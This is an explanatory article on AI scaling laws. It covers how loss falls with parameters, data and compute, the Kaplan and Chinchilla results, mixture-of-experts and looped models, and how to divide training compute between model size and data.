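# Which AI scaling laws are empirically established, and for which axes

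## What a scaling law is and what it takes to establish one

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a measure of an AI system's performance to the amount of one input, such as the model's size, the text it learns from or the computation used to train it. Developers use these formulas mostly for planning. A very large model costs too much to build by trial and error, so a laboratory trains a series of small ones, fits a curve to their results and uses it to predict how a larger one will perform. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) uses results from 485 published models to study how best to make such extrapolations.

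Such a curve is less general than the word "law" suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as regularities that hold within one family of experiments, as long as the architecture, data, training method and evaluation stay comparable. Researchers are still studying why power laws appear at all and what sets their exponents, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) explains. Without a settled theory, the reliability of a scaling law depends on the measurements behind it, which are much better for some inputs than for others.

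### The inputs and the loss

A language model is a neural network. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is the number of parameters. *Tokens* are the pieces of text that the model processes, either short words or fragments of longer ones, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 1.4 tokens per word in its collection of web text.

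Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). For a standard dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token, C is about 6 × N × D. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about another 4N per token. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

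Parameters, data and training compute are the inputs to *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), which usually follows, the model tries tasks and training adjusts it according to the reward it receives. RL compute is the computation used in that stage. *Test-time compute* is the computation a finished model uses to answer a query. Zhao's definition covers sampling several answers, reasoning for longer, searching over partial solutions, and checking or ranking the candidates. These five inputs are the axes along which researchers have proposed scaling laws.

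The usual measure of performance in pretraining is the *loss*. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over text it did not train on. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 7.4 in this example, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

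Small changes in loss matter more than they seem to. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, points out that if the loss per word falls by ΔL, the probability the model assigns to the actual text of n words rises by a factor of e^(nΔL). For a 1,000-word article, a fall of 0.05 per word makes that probability about 5 × 10²¹ times as high.

Reinforcement learning (RL) generally has no cross-entropy loss (another name for the loss just described), and the average reward need not change smoothly as compute grows, as *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) observes. Researchers therefore have to choose what to measure before they can fit a scaling law for RL.

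### What a power law means in numbers

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For loss and model size the simplest version is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where N_c is a fitted constant and α is the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found α to be about 0.076 for parameters. Doubling N then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, a cut of about 5%. Ten times the parameters cut it by 16%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076) times the parameters, which is about 9,000.

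Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope −α, so researchers plot these results on logarithmic axes and check whether the points fall on a straight line. Doubling the number of parameters gives the same 5% improvement at a million parameters as at a billion, though it takes far more compute at a billion. An exponent this small is not very impressive in itself. Hanada attributes the law's influence to its range, because a law that held over many orders of magnitude let researchers use small models to predict the performance of a large one that takes much more compute to train.

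### The 2017 measurements

Credit for the first report of predictable power laws in deep learning usually goes to Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a study from Baidu Research. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) gives it to them, for example. (There were precursors. Hestness and colleagues themselves cite a 2001 experiment by Banko and Brill on telling easily confused words apart, where the errors appear to follow a power law.)

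"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) tested leading models in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The researchers trained the models on samples of each training set, starting from around a thousandth of the data or less and roughly doubling the sample size at each step. For each sample they searched for the best-performing model size, and they scored every model for a task on the same held-out data. The work used about 50 years of GPU time. In all four domains, the error fell as a power of the amount of data once there was enough data for the models to do better than guessing.

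| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Language modelling, by word | Loss | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Language modelling, by character | Loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |

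The last column is calculated from the exponents and assumes that the power law continues that far. Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* reports that earlier theory often predicted an exponent of 1 or 1/2, which would mean that two or four times the data is enough to halve the error. On real tasks, error fell far more slowly as data increased, and it fell most slowly for language.

Better designs shifted the curves but barely changed their exponents. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost exactly the same exponent for word prediction, and changing the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) lowered the loss on character prediction by about 5% with little effect on the exponent.

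The exponent depended on what the team measured and what they held fixed, so it is nearly meaningless when quoted without those details. The same image models had an exponent of 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when the right answer could be anywhere in the top five. In translation, models of a single fixed size followed power laws plus a constant, with exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, compared with 0.128 when the model could grow with the data.

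### Floors and ceilings

No straight line on logarithmic axes can go on forever. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their range, but they accepted that it had to come. The usual remedy is to add a constant:

L = E + A / C^α

Here E is the *irreducible loss*, the floor that the curve approaches, and A is another fitted constant. The power law now applies only to the excess above the floor. If E were 1.7 and a model's loss were 2.7, the excess would be 1.0, and halving it would bring the loss to 2.2.

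The floor is hard to estimate because it lies beyond the data. Hestness and colleagues had not reached it on any real task and could confirm its existence only on toy problems. Zhao warns that an error in the floor also distorts the fitted exponent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted the same kind of law several times, each time to a new set of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of the floor varied wildly.

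Accuracy needs a different curve. A test score starts near the level of chance and cannot pass 100%, so it tends to follow a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a power law fitted to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours implied an eventual score of 1.0, but the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. Leaving out the results below 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power-law estimate to 0.74. A sigmoid gave 0.645, and its estimate barely changed when the same results were left out.

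*Universal scaling law* (2026) reaches a similar result by transforming the score first. It replaces accuracy with ln((acc − a) / (1 − acc)), where a is the accuracy floor, and fits a power law to the transformed score. This score has no upper limit, so the objection to a power law no longer applies.

### Laws in an input and trends over time

People also use "scaling law" for curves with a date on the horizontal axis. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the example of a scaling law is a plot from an OpenAI blog that shows the compute used to train each model against the year. That curve describes how much developers chose to spend and what chips they could buy, and it includes no measure of performance.

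A scaling law combined with steady growth in its input produces a trend over time, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. The loss then drops by about 7% a year. If compute only doubled each year, the yearly drop would shrink to about 3.4%, but the scaling law would still hold. Trends over time also reflect better algorithms and better data, which a law in one input is meant to hold constant. Steady yearly progress or a break in it is therefore only weak evidence for or against any particular scaling law.

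### Four tests

To count as established, a scaling law must hold over a wide range, predict the results of larger runs, be replicated independently, and have fitted values that remain stable. A good fit to the original data is not enough, because the curve may still be useless for planning.

Range matters because a short stretch of almost any smooth curve looks straight. In RL on language models, the plateau of the sigmoid usually appears only at amounts of compute that most groups can't afford, so some of them fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried both, and both fitted with an average R² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) above 0.99, so the data could not show whether performance levels off or keeps rising without limit. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) includes a range of many orders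 of magnitude in its definition of a power law. By that standard, Kaplan and colleagues had stronger support for some of their laws than for others, since they reported eight orders of magnitude for compute, six for parameters and a little over two for data.

Predicting new runs is a harder test of a formula than fitting existing ones, since a formula with enough free constants can fit any set of points. One way to test prediction is to fit the formula without the most expensive runs, then check how closely it predicts their losses. *Skaling* (2026) did this with 112 expensive runs from an existing collection. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%. The error was about four times as large for the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and which gives loss as a function of both N and D. An error above 2% is not small when doubling a model's size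 improves loss by only 5%.

The distance of the extrapolation also matters. The laws in *Small-Scale Experiments* extrapolated successfully across one order of magnitude and became unreliable beyond that. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) attributes this to uncertainty about the exponent, which makes the forecast uncertain in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. If an exponent is off by 0.005, the predicted excess loss is off by about 3.5% at a thousand times the input and by 7% at a million times.

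Replication by other groups catches errors that the original team missed. In an early successful case, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reported experiments on the joint effect of model size and data that agreed closely with OpenAI's separate results on language modelling, and it notes that OpenAI confirmed its findings at a much larger scale. But when *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data behind the Chinchilla formula, it found that the published fit described the data poorly. Such checks are often impossible because papers leave out details that another group would need to reproduce the result. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which used power laws, and found such omissions in most of them.

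Stability matters more for the exponents than for the other constants. Kaplan and colleagues say that N_c depends on how text is split into tokens and has no fundamental meaning. But if an exponent varies as easily, so does the forecast. An exponent can change with the choice of runs. When every model in a study gets, say, 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise in proportion, and no fit can separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* finds that more elaborate formulas also have this weakness. An exponent can also change with how parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and word positions, out of N, while the Chinchilla team included them.

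Scaling laws are less reliable for scores on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that the trend can change greatly between experimental set-ups, even with the same text and the same task. It describes scaling laws as "investigator-specific" to some extent and advises each group to verify a law in its own setting before relying on it.

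## Model size and fresh data: the law for prediction loss

The best-known scaling laws describe how a language model's pretraining loss falls as model size and the amount of training text increase. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a separate power law for each, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind combined the two in one formula. Other groups have since extended that formula to new kinds of model.

### Three power laws from 2020

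Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with Transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The training text came from 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It totaled about 23 billion tokens, and the smallest sample they trained on had 22 million.

The team measured the effect of each input by keeping the others plentiful. For model size, they trained models of different sizes on all the text until the loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they trained one 36-layer model on samples of different sizes and stopped each run when its loss on unseen text stopped improving. For compute, they recorded which model size reached the lowest loss at each budget. They then corrected for having used the same batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates)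 throughout.

| Input | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the loss therefore falls faster with data than with parameters for the same relative increase. Compute has the smallest exponent because it must be split between a larger model and more text.

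A law that predicts loss from parameter count N alone can only work if the model's shape hardly matters. Kaplan and colleagues checked this by changing the number and width of the layers while holding N roughly constant. A wide 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a narrower 48-layer model.

They also varied N and D together. A model that is too large for its training text *overfits*: it learns peculiarities of that text and stops improving on anything else. The penalty depended on N^0.74 / D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid it. The formula they fitted was

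L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

where α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and D_c is a constant like N_c. It fitted well except on the smallest samples, of about 20 million tokens, where overfitting began very early. It has no floor, however, so with unlimited parameters and data it gives a loss of zero.

### One formula for size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. They fitted

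L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

and found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Another group's re-fit later changed these constants, but the form has lasted.

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training. The third term is the extra loss from limited training, since a real model makes a finite number of updates on a sample of all possible text. Model size and the amount of data each affect only their own term.

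D here means fresh text. No run used more tokens than the whole collection contained, so the models were nearly always reading a passage for the first time, and their loss during training was a fair estimate of their loss on unseen text. (Repeated text is worth less and needs a law of its own.)

Hoffmann and colleagues compare their exponents with theory, which gives 1/2 for size in simple two-layer networks and at most 1/2 for data. Both fitted exponents are lower, so loss falls more slowly with size and data than it would with exponents of 1/2.

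The 2022 formula's size exponent of 0.34 describes only the part of the loss above the floor, while the 0.076 of Kaplan and colleagues describes the whole loss, so the two can't be compared directly. With unlimited data, the 2022 formula gives a loss of 2.46 at 100 million parameters and 2.04 at a billion. A straight line between those points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.081, which is close to 0.076. Between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, the slope is only 0.021. For that tenfold increase, the 2020 law implies a 16% cut in loss and the 2022 formula implies less than 5%. The two laws roughly agree on how fast loss falls near the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured, but disagree badly above it.

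### Chinchilla and Gopher

DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a smaller model with more text would do better at about the same cost, and they trained Chinchilla to test this. Their formula gives the following predictions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
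| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term, A / N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B / D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The data term is larger than the size term in both models, making up 83% of Gopher's excess over the floor and 66% of Chinchilla's. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters, which raises its loss by 0.031, and nearly five times the text, which lowers it by 0.088. By this formula, making Gopher bigger could not have brought its loss down to Chinchilla's, because even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.94 after 300 billion tokens.

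The predicted loss gap of 0.057 corresponds to about 5.5% lower perplexity. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher. Some of the improvement may have come from Chinchilla's newer optimizer, AdamW, which Hoffmann and colleagues found gives better results than the one used for Gopher.

### What counts as a parameter

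In a standard dense model, N stands for both how much the model can store and how much computation it does for each token. Other designs separate the two, so it is unclear which number belongs in the law.

The problem exists on a small scale even in dense models. A model looks up only one vocabulary entry per token, so embedding parameters add storage but very little computation. When Kaplan and colleagues included these parameters in N, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on N. Models of different depths fell on a single line once the embedding parameters were excluded, except those with fewer than two layers or an extreme shape.

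"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" leaves embedding parameters out of its measure of model size. With its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million ordinary parameters and 6.6 million embedding parameters, or 17 times as many. In its 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the embeddings add less than 6%. Whether to count embeddings therefore hardly matters for a large model, but it can bend a curve that researchers fit to small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues did count them, and this difference is one source of the dispute over how to divide compute between model size and data.

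In *mixture-of-experts* models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters, N, can therefore be many times the number active for any one token, N_a. Training compute is about 6 × N_a × D, where D is the number of training tokens, because experts that aren't picked for a token don't process it.

Experiments suggest that both numbers affect the loss. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, a study from Tencent, ran 446 experiments with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters and 10 to 50 billion tokens. They arrived at

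L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β + c / N_a^α + h × N_a / N

where a, b, c and h are fitted constants. Total and active parameters share the exponent α because separate fits gave almost the same value for each. The last term raises the loss when too large a share of the parameters is active. In these experiments N stayed constant, so increasing N_a meant having fewer and larger experts, which left the router with fewer combinations to choose from.

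A fuller version of the law adds the number of active experts and the proportion of those experts that every token uses. The Tencent team tested it on models with up to 9 billion total parameters and 100 billion tokens. The law's average error in the loss was about 0.006, compared with 0.015 and 0.018 for two earlier laws that the team re-fitted to the same runs.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple, used sparsity, S, the proportion of experts that are inactive for a given token. Their law is

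L = e + a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

Here e is the floor on the loss. The researchers fitted the formula without any of the models at 98% sparsity, then tested it on those models. For a given amount of training computation, the loss kept falling as models became sparser and their total size grew. A sparser model needs less computation per token, so it can train on more text with the same total computation.

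The Tencent team seem to disagree because they asked a different question. They looked for the best active share with N and D held constant, without counting the extra compute needed to activate more parameters. They put it at 20% for a model with a trillion parameters and 43% for one with 20 billion. When they required a minimum improvement from each extra percentage point of active parameters, their recommended share fell to between 5% and 9%.

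Both formulas are better read as descriptions of the range each team measured than as literal laws. If a model grows with the same proportion of its parameters active, the term h × N_a / N stays constant, and so does Apple's c / (1 − S)^λ. Both formulas therefore imply a minimum loss that depends on the model's design, even though the unpredictability of text does not depend on it.

Other work suggests that the right formula for mixture-of-experts models is unsettled. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested an earlier law based on the number of experts and found that it fails for modern, very sparse models. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), the effect of sparsity changed with total size, so a law that adds a separate term for each cannot fit the results. There is also no agreed theory for choosing between the formulas. *Generalization and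 Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on error in which the size term depends only on active parameters. The bound is compatible with experiments where total parameters also help, but it doesn't explain them.

Models with the same loss may also differ in ability. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss. They suspect this is because sparser models use less computation per token.

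*Looped* models pass a token's internal representation through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues tried an early version, which did slightly better than a standard Transformer with the same number of parameters but needed more compute per parameter.

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for looped models. In earlier designs, the internal signal could grow with every pass until training broke down, so they first limited how much of the signal carries over from one pass to the next. They then fixed the number of parameters and split each compute budget between loops and training text in different ways. Results were best when both increased together, each as a power of compute.

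With 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model scored 3 points higher on a collection of benchmarks than a standard Transformer of the same size trained on the same text. It reached up to 87.5% of the quality of a Transformer twice its size. The extra passes use more compute, so looping mainly saves memory. The gains from looping a trained model more times level off quickly. In a 140-million-parameter version, the loss was 3.28 after one pass, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight.

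The joint law of 2022 does not account for the effect of looping, which lowers the loss while N and D stay the same. Prairie and colleagues treat the number of loops as a separate axis. Their largest model was small by current standards, so it is not yet known whether the same power laws hold for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Other text, other architectures and other media

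The law for model size transfers well between kinds of English text. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a broad crawl of the web, none of which they had used for training. The loss was somewhat higher than on the training source, but it fell with model size at nearly the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with two other training sets. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 when they trained on web pages and 0.53 when they trained on computer code, compared with 0.49 for their main collection under the same method.

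Changing the architecture can do more than shift the curve, because the effect can depend on how much context the test allows. Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens.

The widest early test of other media was by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They turned images, video and mathematics problems into sequences of tokens and trained Transformers to predict the next one, with only small changes to the set-up. A power law plus a constant fitted every medium, but with different numbers:

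| Data | Exponent for model size | Floor (loss per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.070 | could not be estimated |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 2.20 |
| Video | 0.24 | 1.01 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The floors are not comparable across media, because a token may be one colour value in an image or a fragment of a word in text. An exponent measured on one kind of data does not apply to another either. The three image rows use the same pictures at different resolutions, and the exponent falls by almost half from the lowest resolution to the highest.

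At the lowest resolution, 8 × 8 pixels, the models had almost reached the floor. For a model with a billion parameters, the fitted law gives an excess above the floor of about 0.02 per token. An 8 × 8 image has 192 tokens, so the total excess is about 4 per image, out of a total loss of about 600. At 32 × 32 pixels, the total excess is about 360. Text was at the other extreme, and even with results from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, Henighan and colleagues could not make a meaningful estimate of the floor.

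They also found that in every medium, the best model size grew as compute to a power of roughly 0.7. Hoffmann and colleagues later put that exponent at about 0.5 for text, so the agreement across media may have come partly from the shared method. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, concludes that mixture-of-experts models and models that combine several media often depart from the traditional patterns. A team working with a new medium or design can reasonably start from the same form of law but has to measure the constants again.

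### Predicting the whole training curve

A standard scaling law predicts only the loss at the end of training. *Universal scaling law*, published by researchers at Meta in November 2026, extends the prediction to the entire run. It uses an earlier finding about families of models that have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. With suitable training settings, the loss curves of small and large models in such a family have nearly the same shape once researchers rescale them. The combined formula is

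L(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) × L₀ + Φ(x) × (E + A / C^α)

where x is the fraction of the run completed, Φ is the shared shape and L₀ is a fitted offset. At the end of the run Φ equals 1, which leaves the ordinary law for compute. At any earlier stage, such as halfway through, the loss follows a power law with the same exponent.

The Meta team fitted the formula to mixture-of-experts models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout training. A harder test used Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters, 80 billion of them active, and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. The forecast extrapolated to about 130 times the compute of the smaller models in the same family. It was off by 0.34% on average and came within 0.3% of the final loss.

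That is a very good result, though a percentage of the total loss makes it look slightly better than it is. Microsoft's own law for these models is

L = 0.696 + 0.428 / (C / 10²²)^0.177

At the compute of MAI-Base-2, this gives a loss of about 0.80, of which only 0.108 lies above the floor. A 0.3% error in the loss is about 2% of that excess, equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 13%. The forecast also relied partly on data from the large model itself, because the Meta team used three of its early checkpoints (copies saved during training), all from the first 23% of the run, to fit the shared shape.

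The same approach worked on a public collection of runs covering 25 training sets, ten model sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and 11 test texts. For one of the training sets, average errors ranged from 0.3% to 1.3% across the test texts, and the worst single error was about 7%. The approach also worked for models that learn from text and images together. The law is "universal" in its form, but each family of models still needs its own fitted constants and shared shape.

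The law also depends on a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters within a family. The ratio was 20 tokens per parameter in most of the team's own language experiments and 625 tokens per active parameter for MAI-Base-2. Because size and data grow together, the fit cannot separate their effects. It also cannot show which parameters matter in a mixture-of-experts model, because the ratio of total to active parameters was also roughly constant in the team's experiments. A developer choosing between a larger model and more text still needs a law with a separate term for each.

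## Training compute: how to divide it between model size and data

A budget of C FLOPs can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and the two will end up with different losses. A scaling law for compute therefore describes the lowest loss available at each budget, and it holds only when developers balance model size and data well. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of training text to its exposure time. More of either brings out finer detail, and the scaling laws give the rate at which one can replace the other.

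### Deriving the best split

The best split follows from the joint law of 2022, L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β, and the cost of training, C = 6ND. With the budget fixed, choosing N also fixes D, because D = C / (6N). Substituting this into the joint law leaves only one unknown:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As N rises, the size term shrinks and the data term grows, since a larger model leaves money for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, then multiplying by N, gives

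α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)). (*Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) sets out similar algebra line by line.) The best model size is thus proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, size and data both grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If α is larger, the size term falls away faster and data has to grow faster than the model.

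With the unrounded constants from 2022, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, the best model size N grows as C^0.46 and the best number of training tokens D grows as C^0.54. For the budget that Hoffmann and colleagues give for Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the best model has 40 billion parameters and is trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Substituting the best N and D into the joint law gives the compute law, in which the loss in excess of the floor falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), or −0.155, so ten times the compute cuts the excess by 30%.

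Loss changes little near the best model size. By the same formula, a model twice the best size has a loss only about 0.005 higher, equivalent to wasting 14% of the compute. A model four times the best size wastes over 40%. Small errors in the split therefore waste little compute, but they are hard to detect. An error in the exponent wastes a lot of compute only after a long extrapolation.

### Two answers

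Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of data as only C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both grew as roughly C^0.5. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 155 times as large and trained on 6.5 times the data under the 2020 result, while both would grow about 32 times under the 2022 result. The fitted curve from 2020 gives a best size of about 800 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget.

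The 2020 advice was plausible because larger models learn more from each token. It therefore seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." Over the next two years, developers made their models much larger but kept the amount of text at around 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
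|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten. In 2021, only a year after their paper, Gopher used about two-thirds as much compute.

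### Three ways to find the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. One used whole training curves from models with 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths of time. They recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and found that the best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

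Their equal-compute method, often called IsoFLOP, is the one later groups have copied most. At each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, they trained models of different sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed. The table illustrates the smallest budget. Its losses are calculated from a corrected version of the joint law, described below, rather than measured in the runs.

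| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 20 billion | 400 | 3.19 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 100 | 3.07 |
| 200 million | 5 billion | 25 | 3.03 |
| 400 million | 2.5 billion | 6 | 3.07 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 3.24 |

For each compute budget, plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve. The smallest models have too few parameters to make full use of their training text, and the largest are trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took the model size at its minimum, and fitted a power law through the nine results. The best model size grew as C^0.49.

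This method finds the optimum directly, without assuming a formula for the loss. But the valley floor is nearly flat, so a little noise can move the estimated lowest point a long way. A parabola is also symmetrical, while the valley implied by the joint law is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale only if α equals β. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in these parabola fits.

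The third method fitted the joint law to all the final losses and derived the optimum from it, as above. It predicted that optimal model size grows as C^0.46, which gave smaller models at large budgets than the other two methods did.

The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the training-curve method. Under that method, the best amount of training data is 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for one with 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be the best choice only with more than 200 times the compute used to train Gopher.

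Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommended model sizes twice. At 10²¹ FLOPs, they trained one model of the size they recommended and one of the size Kaplan and colleagues' results implied, and theirs performed clearly better. The second test, Chinchilla, used about 190 times the compute of their largest equal-compute experiment. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which showed that Gopher's 280 billion parameters were too many for that budget, but comparing two models cannot locate the optimum. Their estimates of the best size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they chose 70 billion partly for practical reasons. They also saw signs that the best size grows more slowly at high compute, in which case even the sizes they recommended may be too large.

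### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so any loss they read partway through was measured while the learning rate was still high, and was worse than a run planned for that length would have reached. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives a version of this explanation, attributing the error to extrapolating from the early stages of training. Two studies from 2024 point to other causes.

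In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song showed that much of the gap could come from leaving embedding parameters out of N while studying small models. They found that the total parameter count in the Chinchilla experiments was close to

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out embeddings. Because embeddings dominate only in small models, going from a million other parameters to a billion multiplies N by 1,000 but the total by only about 180. Measured without embeddings, the best model size therefore seems to grow much faster with compute than it really does.

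To check whether this effect was large enough, Pearce and Song used the joint law from the Chinchilla work to simulate training 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. They left out the embeddings and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the joint law they used, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 study. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings included and 0.74 without them.

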